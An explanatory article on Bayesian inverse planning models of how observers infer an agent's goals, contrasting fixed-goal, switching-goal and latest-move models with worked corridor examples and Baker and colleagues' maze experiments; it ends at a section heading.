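# Bayesian inverse planning models of agents who switch goals

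## How observers infer a goal from actions

Bayesian inverse planning models describe how an observer, either a person or a program, infers an agent's goal from its actions. The models come from cognitive science, and AI researchers have since built them into systems that have to guess what a person wants. Each model describes how a sensible agent would act to reach a given goal. The observer uses that description in reverse to work out which goal would have led such an agent to take the observed actions.

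Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce the problem with a woman on a street who stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. They suggest that she may be moving erratically towards her original destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying on to the next thing. All three explanations fit what she has done so far, but they predict different behavior later. She should turn round again soon if she is moving erratically, but not if she has a new destination, and if she stopped to post a letter, she may well make the same detour tomorrow. In these models, a change of mind is a goal switch, in which one final goal replaces another. The mailbox is a subgoal, a place the woman meant to pass through on the way to an unchanged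 final goal.

The woman first appeared in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2006), with a different list of explanations for her behaviour. She might have realised that she was going the wrong way, remembered something she had left behind, or seen someone she wanted to avoid. Most of these explanations depend on what she knows or notices. The later list is narrower, and each item on it corresponds to a model that the researchers could build and test.

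### The efficiency assumption

Any path is compatible with any goal if the agent moves inefficiently enough. In *‘Obsessed with goals’*, Csibra and Gergely therefore treat goal attribution as an inverse problem that observers can solve only with further assumptions. Inverse planning assumes that agents tend to take the most efficient route to their goal that their surroundings allow.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the philosophical version of this idea, the "intentional stance". An observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett advises starting from ideal rationality and revising downward as circumstances dictate. He calls cases of irrationality knotty and sets them aside. Inverse planning cannot set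 them aside, because a person who turns round in the street may be acting irrationally.

Developmental psychologists have found something like these expectations in infants. Their experiments bear on two parts of the assumption, one of which is that goals persist. In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the old one, and psychologists interpret longer looking as a sign of surprise. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes a later study in which 14-month-olds attributed a goal to a person who switched objects, but only if the person had first acted on the same object three times in a row.

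Observers also consider whether an action is efficient. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Csibra and two co-workers reported that infants of that age could judge whether an action made sense as a means to its goal. In experiments of this kind, one group of infants grew used to seeing a circle jump in a curve over an obstacle to reach another object. A second group saw the same curve with nothing in the way. The experimenters then showed both groups a scene in which the obstacle stood off to one side. Infants from the first group looked longer at the old curve, now a needless detour, than at a new straight path. The second group looked equally at both, as if unsure of the circle's goal. A control experiment in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* also found that 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at a needless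 detour (the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, was about 324).

Efficiency means more than taking the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, note that infants also consider the number of steps in an action, and do not automatically prefer a short route if it requires squeezing through a narrow gap. They also argue that infants can do this without a theory of other minds, because they can relate an action to a goal and an obstacle in the world without considering what the agent believes. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this the "teleological stance", and it is the version that Baker and colleagues formalized mathematically.

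### From costs to choices

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of an agent that chooses a sequence of actions. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the cost of every action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Baker and colleagues give golf as one example. The state includes the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, the transition probabilities reflect that a difficult shot could land almost anywhere, and each shot has a cost of 1.

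Their experiments used a simpler world, a grid with walls in which the agent could stand still or move in eight directions. A straight step cost 1, a diagonal step √2, and standing still also cost 1, so the agent could not reduce its total cost by waiting. Every move succeeded. Costs stopped once the agent reached its goal, so an efficient agent took the shortest unblocked path.

To compare actions, the agent needs to know how good each one is for its goal g. Let V_g(s) be minus the total cost that the agent can expect to pay between state s and the goal. The value of taking action a in state s is then

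Q_g(s, a) = −C(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_g(s′),

where C(a) is the cost of the action and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Take a corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other, and an agent that can only step left or right at a cost of 1. If A is d steps away and the agent goes straight there afterwards, a step towards A has the value −d. A step the other way has the value −(d + 2), since the agent pays for the wrong step and again for undoing it. The gap is 2 wherever the agent stands.

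A perfect planner would take the better step every time. The models use the softmax rule instead:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a)).

The parameter β is the agent's determinism. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest. In the corridor the odds of a step towards the goal against a step away are exp(2β) to 1, so a β of about 0.69 gives 4 to 1, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. (Baker and colleagues compute values for an agent that will go on making mistakes later, which would give the same odds at a lower β.)

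*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an argument for the exponential form that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on the other available actions. With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. So the function f that turns differences into ratios must satisfy f(x) f(y) = f(x + y), and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials, exp(βx). The premise can fail when options are near-duplicates. If a walker faces two almost identical doors on the left and one on the right, all equally good, softmax gives her a two-thirds probability of going left, though she may be equally likely to go left or right. Pitis offers the premise as a standard for designing artificial agents, so the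 argument does not show that people choose this way.

### What the planner leaves out

Softmax makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but it treats each mistake as independent, whereas people's errors often follow a pattern. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that noisy rationality cannot represent systematic departures from the best choice, such as relying on rules of thumb or settling for the first acceptable option. Richer accounts of error try to repair this. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows how heavily goal inference depends on the efficiency assumption. Even a preference for simpler models of decision-making cannot rule out the possibility that people act to frustrate their own wishes. In the corridor, for example, an agent that wants B and takes the worse step 80% of the time moves exactly like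 an agent that wants A and takes the better step 80% of the time. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two, so the observer has to assume that agents tend to act efficiently.

These models also leave out the agent's beliefs and assume that it sees everything the observer sees. A woman who hurries to a shop she wrongly thinks is open, then turns back at the door, has acted sensibly given what she believed. Csibra and Gergely accept that efficiency in the real world is the wrong test in such cases. Later models infer the agent's beliefs as well. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does so with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state, and the observer estimates the agent's goal and belief together.

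Much behaviour may involve no real planning. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces the planner with short computer programs that represent an agent's habits and conventions. A language model writes the programs, and Bayesian inference weighs them by how well they fit the agent's behaviour. This approach suits a commuter following a routine better than a stranger in a new maze, where an observer can start inferring the goal from the first step by assuming the stranger moves efficiently.

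Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they never told participants the agent's costs or how reliably it moved. They think it plausible that people already have assumptions about both, and leave a direct test to future research.

### Running the planner backwards

The softmax rule gives the probability of actions given a goal. The observer wants the probability of a goal given actions, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

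P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) P(g).

P(g) is the prior, how likely the goal seemed before the agent moved. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, which the observer gets by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the individual steps. Combining the two gives the posterior, which is high for goals that were already plausible and that make the observed steps likely. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) still uses this calculation, computing a new posterior over the other agent's goals at every time step.

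The 2006 paper tested whether people's judgments shift gradually, as the rule implies. Sixteen observers watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese through a box with one internal wall. They had been told that the mouse took a fairly direct route from wherever it started. In one condition, it did so on all four runs. In the other, it always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first run was the same in both conditions. After each run, the observers rated from 1 to 7 which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point. In the first condition, they favoured the direct path throughout. In the second, they favoured it just as strongly after the first run, but shifted towards the detour with each further run.

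Ratings should shift gradually when a prior trades off against a likelihood. The goal "the cheese, by way of that spot" is improbable at first, but each further run through the spot is more probable under it than under "the cheese". The model reproduced the gradual shift, but Baker and colleagues fitted a curve with free parameters to turn the model's odds into ratings, so the agreement lies more in the shape of the change than in its exact size.

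### One goal throughout

In the simplest inverse planning model, the fixed-goal model, the agent has one goal throughout. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, treat this model as a special case of two richer models, one in which the goal can change and one that allows subgoals.

In the corridor example, the agent steps towards its current goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The observer starts with even odds between A and B. A step towards A is four times as likely if the goal is A as if it is B, so it multiplies the odds on A by 4. A step towards B divides them by 4. Suppose the agent takes three steps towards A and then two towards B.

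| Step | Direction | Odds, A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | towards A | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | towards A | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | towards A | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | towards B | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | towards B | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

The observer still puts the probability of A at 0.80, even though the agent has turned round and kept going. Only the number of steps in each direction matters, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Two steps towards B followed by three towards A would also give odds of 4 to 1, although the agent's latest movements would then all point to A. The 2007 paper predicts that if people reasoned this way, they would weigh old and recent movements equally and react slowly when new evidence conflicted with the old.

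Changing β does not help either. After three steps towards A and two towards B, the odds always favour A by as much as they would after a single step towards A. These odds are 1.5 to 1 for an erratic agent that steps towards its goal with probability 0.6, and 19 to 1 for a reliable one that does so with probability 0.95. The more competent the observer assumes the agent to be, the more strongly the observer still favours A after the turn.

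The fixed-goal model can explain a reversal only as noise. If A was the goal all along, the path contains two mistakes, and if B was, it contains three. The observer picks the goal that requires fewer mistakes. The model therefore treats the woman in the street as an erratic walker with a low β. The 2009 paper points out a drawback of this explanation, which is that a low β fits most paths moderately well but none of them closely. A high β fits direct paths very well and erratic ones very badly.

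The delay also grows with the number of steps the agent first took towards its old goal. After twenty steps towards A, the agent must take twenty towards B before the observer again considers the two goals equally likely. In a corridor, that returns the agent to its starting point.

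## A model in which the goal can change

The fixed-goal model responds slowly to the turn in the corridor because it does not allow the agent to switch goals from A to B. The switching-goal model, which Baker and colleagues set out in 2007, allows this by adding one parameter, the switch probability γ. This is the observer's prior probability that the goal changes after any one step.

Each step now has its own goal. Let g_t be the goal behind step t, and let k be the number of possible goals. The goal behind the first step comes from the prior, and after that

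P(g_t = i | g_{t−1} = j) = 1 − γ if i = j, and γ/(k − 1) otherwise.

The agent keeps its goal with probability 1 − γ. If it switches, each of the other k − 1 goals is equally likely to be the new one. The rest of the planner is unchanged, so the agent still chooses each step by the softmax rule for its current goal.

This is a hidden Markov model. The hidden state is the goal, which changes with probabilities that depend only on its present value, and the visible output at each moment is the agent's step. In the textbook version, the output depends only on the hidden state. Here it also depends on the agent's position, but the observer can see that, so the calculations work in the same way.

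The rule is a crude account of how people change their minds. In the 2007 paper, goals change "for reasons unknown to observers", and the probability of switching doesn't depend on how close the agent is to its goal or how long it has held that goal. The agent also plans each step as if its goal will never change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) objects that a memoryless chain cannot represent switching caused by fatigue or satiation, which build up with experience. The Markov assumption remains in use. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) adopts it to predict where a moving target will go, and notes that many Bayesian prediction methods still assume a single fixed goal.

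### Judging the current goal

An online judgment is a judgment of the agent's current goal from the actions seen so far. The observer can compute it with the forward recursion, which carries forward only the current probability of each goal. This is enough because the next goal depends only on the present one. Without the recursion, the observer could list every possible sequence of goals and work out how well each explains the path, but three goals and thirteen steps give 3¹³ sequences, or about 1.6 million.

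Each update has two parts. Before seeing step t, which we can call a_t, the observer allows for a possible switch by adding up all the ways in which the agent could have come to have each goal:

P(g_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}) = Σ P(g_t | g_{t−1}) P(g_{t−1} | a_1, …, a_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the possible previous goals g_{t−1}. The observer then sees the step and applies Bayes' rule:

P(g_t | a_1, …, a_t) ∝ P(a_t | g_t) P(g_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

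In the corridor, the agent steps towards its current goal with probability 0.8. Let γ be 0.1. If A has probability p after one step, its predicted probability for the next is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. After the first step towards A, p is 0.8, so the prediction for the second step is 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. The second step also goes towards A, which has probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.2 if it is B. The weights are therefore 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 for A and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for B. Dividing 0.592 by the total, 0.644, gives A a probability of 0.92. The table shows the calculation for all five steps.

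| Step | Direction | Predicted probability of A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | towards A | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 2 | towards A | 0.740 | 0.592 | 0.052 | 0.92 |
| 3 | towards A | 0.835 | 0.668 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
| 4 | towards B | 0.862 | 0.172 | 0.110 | 0.61 |
| 5 | towards B | 0.588 | 0.118 | 0.329 | 0.26 |

Under the fixed-goal model, A still had a probability of 0.80 after the fifth step. When the goal can change, the order of the steps also matters. If the agent took the two steps towards B first and then the three towards A, the final probability of A would be 0.91.

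The observer no longer takes long to recognise a switch to B after a long walk towards A. With these numbers, the probability of A levels off at about 0.96 however far the agent walks, because the observer always allows for a switch. After twenty steps towards A, one step towards B lowers the probability to 0.63, and a second lowers it to 0.28.

Assuming a more reliable agent now weakens the case for A after the turn instead of strengthening it. Suppose the agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.95 and γ is still 0.1. After three steps towards A, the first step towards B lowers the probability of A to 0.31, and the second lowers it to 0.03. A reliable agent rarely steps the wrong way by accident, so a switch becomes the better explanation.

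### Judging an earlier goal

A retrospective judgment is a judgment about the goal an agent had at an earlier moment, made after seeing what followed. An example is judging what the agent wanted at step 3 after seeing it turn round. The forward recursion gave A a probability of 0.95 at step 3, but that calculation did not use steps 4 and 5.

A second recursion, running backwards from the end of the path, supplies the missing evidence. Let b_t(g) be the probability of all the steps after step t if the goal at step t was g. Nothing follows the last step, so its value there is 1 for every goal. Earlier values come from

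b_t(g_t) = Σ P(g_{t+1} | g_t) P(a_{t+1} | g_{t+1}) b_{t+1}(g_{t+1}),

where the sum runs over the possible next goals g_{t+1}. Once the goal and the agent's position at step t are known, the earlier steps reveal nothing more about the later ones. The observer can therefore multiply the two kinds of evidence:

P(g_t | all steps) ∝ P(g_t | a_1, …, a_t) b_t(g_t).

Statisticians call this the forward-backward algorithm. For step 3 in the corridor, it starts with the probability of the final step towards B, given each possible goal at step 4:

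b_4(A) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

b_4(B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

It then goes back one more step, to the probability of both steps towards B given each possible goal at step 3:

b_3(A) = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.106

b_3(B) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.538

The forward probabilities at step 3 were 0.953 for A and 0.047 for B. Multiplying gives 0.953 × 0.106 = 0.101 for A and 0.047 × 0.538 = 0.025 for B, so A has a retrospective probability of 0.80.

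That is the same as the probability of A after a single step towards it. The two steps towards B after step 3 cancel out the two steps towards A before it, so only step 3 is left.

| Step | Direction | Online probability of A | Retrospective probability of A | Retrospective, fixed-goal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | towards A | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 2 | towards A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | towards A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
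| 4 | towards B | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 5 | towards B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The biggest revision is at step 4. Based on the path up to that point, the agent might have been heading for A and slipped. Step 5 also went towards B, which makes a slip less likely. The fixed-goal model gives the same answer in every row because it uses one goal to explain the whole path.

Neither recursion takes long to run. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that finding the most probable sequence of goals in this model is also tractable, meaning that the time needed grows at a manageable rate as the path gets longer. In the corridor, that sequence is A, A, A, B, B. The proof relies on each goal being linked only to its neighbours and to its own step. If an agent can pursue several goals at once and any of them can affect any step,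 the problem becomes NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no algorithm can solve every case quickly. Blokpoel and colleagues argue that it stays manageable when the agent has few simultaneous goals, or when one explanation is far more probable than the rest.

### How γ sets the rate of forgetting

Allowing for a switch pulls the observer's probabilities towards an even split. If a goal has probability p after one step, its predicted probability for the next is

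1/k + (1 − γk/(k − 1)) (p − 1/k).

The distance from an even split, p − 1/k, shrinks by the same factor at every step. In the corridor, that factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. If the observer loses sight of the agent after step 3, when A has a probability of 0.95, that probability falls to 0.73 three steps later. In the fixed-goal model, it would stay at 0.98 indefinitely.

New evidence can overturn old evidence much faster than this drift does. With γ at 0.1, the predicted odds on the agent's present goal never exceed 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, however long it has pursued that goal, so an observation that favours another goal by more than 9 to 1 is enough to change the observer's mind. If the new steps fit both goals equally well, the old evidence fades only gradually and still determines the judgment. Baker and colleagues describe this in the 2009 paper as an "adaptive forgetting factor".

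The next table shows the online probability of A in the corridor for different values of γ.

| γ | Step 1 (A) | Step 2 (A) | Step 3 (A) | Step 4 (B) | Step 5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

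The top row is the fixed-goal model. In the bottom row, each judgment depends only on the step just taken. A higher γ makes the observer quicker to notice the turn, but less able to build up confidence from several steps that agree. The probability of A after step 5 is lower at γ = 0.25 than at γ = 0.5 because at 0.25 the observer remembers enough to count both steps towards B.

### Two definitions of γ

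The bottom row of the table is the latest-move heuristic, which uses only the most recent movement to infer the goal. The 2007 version of the model reduces to this heuristic when γ = (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals and about 0.67 for three. At that value, the agent is equally likely to keep its old goal or switch to any one of the others, each with probability 1/k, so the old goal has no influence on the new one.

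When γ is above (k − 1)/k, the agent is less likely to keep its goal than to switch to any particular alternative. At γ = 1, the agent changes its goal after every step. With two goals, it would alternate between A and B, so a step towards A would be evidence that the next step will be towards B.

The 2009 paper puts the latest-move heuristic at γ = 1 instead. It explains γ only in words, as the probability that an agent will change its goal after an action, which sounds the same as the 2007 definition. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same models and experiments, writes out the mathematics and shows that the two definitions differ. In the thesis, γ is the probability that the agent picks a goal afresh, and it may happen to pick the one it already had:

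P(g_t = i | g_{t−1} = j) = (1 − γ) [i = j] + γθ_i,

where [i = j] is 1 if the goals are the same and 0 otherwise, and θ_i is the probability of picking goal i. At γ = 1, the agent picks afresh every time and the previous goal has no influence, so the same limit is now at 1.

When all k goals are equally likely, a newly picked goal differs from the current one with probability (k − 1)/k, so the probability of a real switch is γ(k − 1)/k, as Baker points out in a footnote. The corridor's switch probability of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of 0.2 under this definition. In the 2009 paper, a γ of 0.25 best fitted people's online judgments, which means a real switch about once every six steps with the three goals used in the experiments. Anyone comparing values of γ between the two papers has to convert them first, although both versions describe the same model when every goal is equally likely.

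The θ in the thesis version allows some goals to be more popular than others, whereas the 2007 rule treats every alternative goal as equally likely. If an observer knows that an office worker goes to the coffee machine far more often than to the stationery cupboard, the coffee machine is the better guess when the worker's goal may have changed. The observer can also learn θ by watching many trips and use it to predict the next one.

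The latest-move heuristic ignores earlier moves, but in these papers it still relies on the planner. An agent that steps away from a goal to get round a wall therefore still counts as moving towards it, whereas a rule that measured only straight-line distance would get this wrong. Baker took the idea for the heuristic from simpler rules based on motion, such as whether the distance between two objects is shrinking, and wrote it as a limit of the switching-goal model so that the heuristic and the model could be compared.

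### Switches that become rarer

If γ is constant, an agent that keeps going long enough will almost certainly switch goals. If γ is 0.1, the probability that the agent keeps one goal through 100 opportunities to switch is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a prior under which switches become rarer. They wanted to calculate whether a moving object is better described as an agent with a goal or as a "device" that reacts mechanically to its surroundings. An agent that changes its goal can look like a poor planner, so they borrowed a method from data compression that allows for switches. After step t, the agent picks a goal afresh with probability 1/(t + 1). That is 1/2 after the first step, 1/3 after the second and 1/21 after the twentieth. The weight of each goal for the next step is

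t/(t + 1) × (its current probability) + 1/(t + 1) × (its initial probability).

As in the 2009 model, the newly picked goal can be the same as the old one. Orseau and colleagues describe this as a slight simplification of the original method, in which every switch leads to a different goal.

The probability of never picking afresh in t opportunities is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1), which simplifies to 1/(t + 1). After 100 opportunities it is still 1 in 101. If an agent never changes its goal, allowing for a switch therefore lowers the log probability of its path by at most log(t + 1). With a constant γ, the reduction can keep growing in proportion to the length of the path.

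In the corridor, this prior gives A probabilities of 0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.53 and 0.22 over the five steps. After the turn, the probability of A falls slightly faster than with a constant γ of 0.1, because this prior makes early switches more likely. It falls more slowly when the turn comes after a long walk. If the agent takes twenty steps towards A and then turns, the probability of A falls from 0.99 to 0.88, then 0.62, then 0.28. With the constant γ, it reached 0.28 after two steps instead of three.

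Orseau and colleagues apply a switching prior to the path of an object that heads for one balloon in a grid of walls, then turns away before arriving and goes to a green one. They score each explanation by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. An agent with a fixed goal scores 92.1, a device scores 64.5 and an agent that can switch goals scores 30.3. Without switching, the model would have classed the object as a device. This is a single path chosen as an illustration, and a constant γ might have worked as well.

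The 1/(t + 1) rate depends on how long the observer has been watching, which has no obvious connection to the agent's state of mind. Someone the observer has watched all morning may be just as likely to change plans as someone who has just come into view. The prior makes sense if the observer does not know how often switches happen and most paths contain few of them. It works less well for a delivery driver, who takes on new destinations at a steady rate all day.

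### Tracking the time since the last change

The chance of a switch could depend instead on how long the agent has had its current goal. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a general method that can represent this. The method was not designed for goals. Adams and MacKay tested whether it could detect abrupt changes in the processes behind well-drilling measurements, daily stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters.

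The method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. At each step, a run either continues and grows by one or ends and starts again from zero. The probability that it ends is given by the hazard function H. If P_gap(τ) is the prior probability that a run lasts exactly τ steps, then

H(τ) = P_gap(τ) / Σ P_gap(t),

where the sum runs over all t from τ upwards. This is the probability that a run ends at length τ, given that it has lasted that long. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length. For each one, it asks how well the data since the last change predict the latest observation, and multiplies by H for a change or by 1 − H for no change.

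If run lengths follow a geometric distribution with an average of λ, the hazard is always 1/λ and the process has no memory. In the corridor, a run is a stretch of steps since the agent last picked a goal afresh. With λ = 5, the agent does so with probability 0.2 after each step, which is equivalent to a switch probability of 0.1 when there are two goals. After the five steps, the possible runs look like this:

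| Current run began at | Steps in the run | Probability of this run | Probability of A within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | B | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Step 4 | B, B | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Step 3 | A, B, B | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Step 2 | A, A, B, B | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Step 1 | A, A, A, B, B | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The most probable run began at step 4, where the agent turned. Averaging the last column, weighted by each run's probability, gives A a probability of 0.26. The forward recursion gives the same answer because, with a constant hazard, both methods make the same assumptions.

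The hazard can vary with the length of a run. An observer who believes that people rarely abandon a goal they have just adopted might give short runs a low hazard. An observer who saw the agent set out and was certain that every goal lasts at least ten steps would have to treat the turn at step 4 as noise.

The observer's prior depends on whether they saw the agent set out. Adams and MacKay distinguish data that begin at a change, such as a game watched from the start, from data that begin partway through a run, such as recent climate records. In the second case, the observer needs a prior over how long the run has already lasted. The same is true when a woman comes into view halfway down a street.

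The method also assumes that what happens after a change is independent of what came before. For goals, this means that the probability of each new goal depends only on its general popularity, not on the old goal. Real switches often break this assumption, as when someone finds the bakery closed and heads for another. The 2007 goal model has the same limitation, since it spreads the probability of a switch evenly over the other goals. Adams and MacKay also assume that observations within a run are independent once the underlying process is known. That holds exactly in the corridor, where a step towards the goal has the same probability everywhere. In a maze, the observer also has to take the agent's position into account.

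Tracking run lengths takes more computation than the forward recursion because the number of possible runs grows with every step, and so do the time and memory needed for each update. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable long runs once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per update roughly proportional to the expected run length. The forward recursion stores only one probability per goal, however long the agent walks, because with a constant γ the age of a goal does not affect whether the agent will keep it.

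## What people infer when an agent changes course

The predictions of the fixed-goal and switching-goal models differ most just after an agent turns. Baker and colleagues ran two experiments to test which model better matches people's judgments. Participants watched a small circle move through a maze and judged where it was heading, online in the first experiment and retrospectively in the second. The 2007 and 2009 papers appear to report the same data, although their animation counts and model-fitting methods differ slightly.

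### The maze and the aliens

Each maze was a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. Goal A was always in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, while goal C could be in any of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, between the agent's starting point and the two corners. In some mazes the wall was solid, so the agent had to go around the top of it. In others it had a gap the agent could go through.

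A gap in the wall makes the agent's route informative. If the wall is solid, an efficient agent goes over the top whether it wants A or B, so its early steps reveal little about its goal. If there is a gap, an agent that wants B should go through it, so one that goes over the top probably wants something else or has chosen a poor route.

The researchers drew each path by picking one destination and, if the wall had a gap, deciding whether the agent would go over the wall or through the gap. Some paths were inefficient, but none in either experiment had a change of goal built in. The experiments can therefore show whether people's judgments agree with a model's, but not whether people detect goal switches correctly.

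Sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers took part in the first experiment. The experimenters told them that scientists had collected videos of an intelligent alien species, each showing a different alien moving towards a different goal. Aliens could not pass through walls but could pass through gaps. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached a goal, at what the researchers call a judgment point. The alien left a trail, so participants did not have to remember its route.

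At each judgment point, participants chose the most likely goal, then rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale from "Equally likely" through "Half as likely" to "Extremely unlikely". To compare the ratings with a model's probabilities, the researchers scaled each person's three ratings to add up to 1 and averaged them across participants. The shortest animations came first, so nobody saw how a path continued before judging its beginning.

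### Judging the goal as the alien moves

People's ratings depended closely on the layout of the maze. When the wall was solid, they rated goals A and B about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall and turned towards one of them. When the wall had a gap but the alien went over the top, they rated B less likely well before the alien reached the other side. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the shortcut through the gap.

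When the alien went through the gap, people rated B most likely and A about half as likely. If the alien then turned up towards A, they changed their answer to A. In some mazes the gap was also on the shortest route to C. When the alien approached the gap in those mazes, people rated C more likely and both A and B less likely.

To compare the models, the researchers repeated a test 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 50 data points at random, fitted each model's parameters to them, and measured how well the model predicted the remaining data. This prevents a model from scoring higher just because it has more parameters. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.97 for the switching-goal model, 0.96 for the latest-move heuristic, 0.93 for the subgoal model and 0.82 for the fixed-goal model. The switching-goal model's 0.01 lead over the heuristic was statistically significant (p =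 0.032) but very small.

The correlations are all high partly because most of the animations were easy. If an alien heads straight for A, every model identifies A as the goal, and so do people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the four models made similar predictions on most trials. They answer the objection that the heuristic does almost as well mainly by analyzing the trials where the predictions differ.

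### Two steps that separate the models

These trials come from the mazes with a gap, at judgment points 10 and 11. Suppose the alien has ignored the gap and gone over the top of the wall. By step 10 it is past the wall, and its latest movement fits A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they must have taken the earlier part of the route into account. The heuristic cannot do this, and its ratings for the two goals were nearly equal.

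In some animations, step 11 was as ambiguous as step 10, and people continued to favour A. In others, the alien moved unmistakably towards B, and people switched to B immediately. The fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely at that point, because it counted all the steps over the wall as evidence against B. The subgoal model allowed for the possibility that the alien had meant to visit some spot above the wall on its way to B, but its estimate shifted only weakly towards B.

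| | Favours A at step 10 | Changes to B when step 11 points to B |
|---|---|---|
| People | yes | yes |
| Fixed-goal model | yes | no |
| Subgoal model | yes | weakly |
| Latest-move heuristic | no | yes |
| Switching-goal model | yes | yes |

All of the heuristic's outliers, and most of the outliers for the fixed-goal and subgoal models, came from judgment points 10 and 11 in these mazes. These outliers are better evidence against the heuristic than the overall correlations are. They show that people use the whole route when the latest movement is ambiguous, and that a single clear movement can override the rest of the route.

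A change in people's ratings from goal A to goal B does not show that they explain the turn as a goal switch. They may think that the alien changed its mind, or that it wanted B all along and took an inefficient route, and the rating scale records the same answer in both cases. The 2007 paper was more cautious on a related point, concluding that the first experiment ruled out only the fixed-goal model and left the subgoal model viable.

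An observer could give the same answers without believing in goal switches. Ignoring C, suppose A and B are equally likely at the start. The observer assumes that every alien keeps one goal, but that half of the aliens that want B fail to notice the gap. An alien that goes over the top is then twice as likely to want A as B, which is close to what people said at step 10. If the alien then takes a step towards B, and such a step is four times as likely if it wants B, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of B.

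The fixed-goal model cannot capture this reasoning because softmax treats every step as a separate choice. If the alien wants B, the model counts each step up and over the wall as another mistake. Together these mistakes make B very improbable, even though overlooking the gap is a single mistake that leads to several wasted steps.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) compares people's inferences about an agent's goal with those of models, in a pilot study of only eight people. In one puzzle, an agent picks up a key on what looks like the way to a yellow gem, then goes back for a second key and heads for a blue gem. People's judgments moved from yellow to blue, and so did those of a model that assumes the agent plans imperfectly. A more conventional model, which assumes a noisy agent, still gave yellow a high probability after the agent had turned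 back. Over ten paths, the first model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, and the second model's at 0.80.

### Asking about an earlier goal

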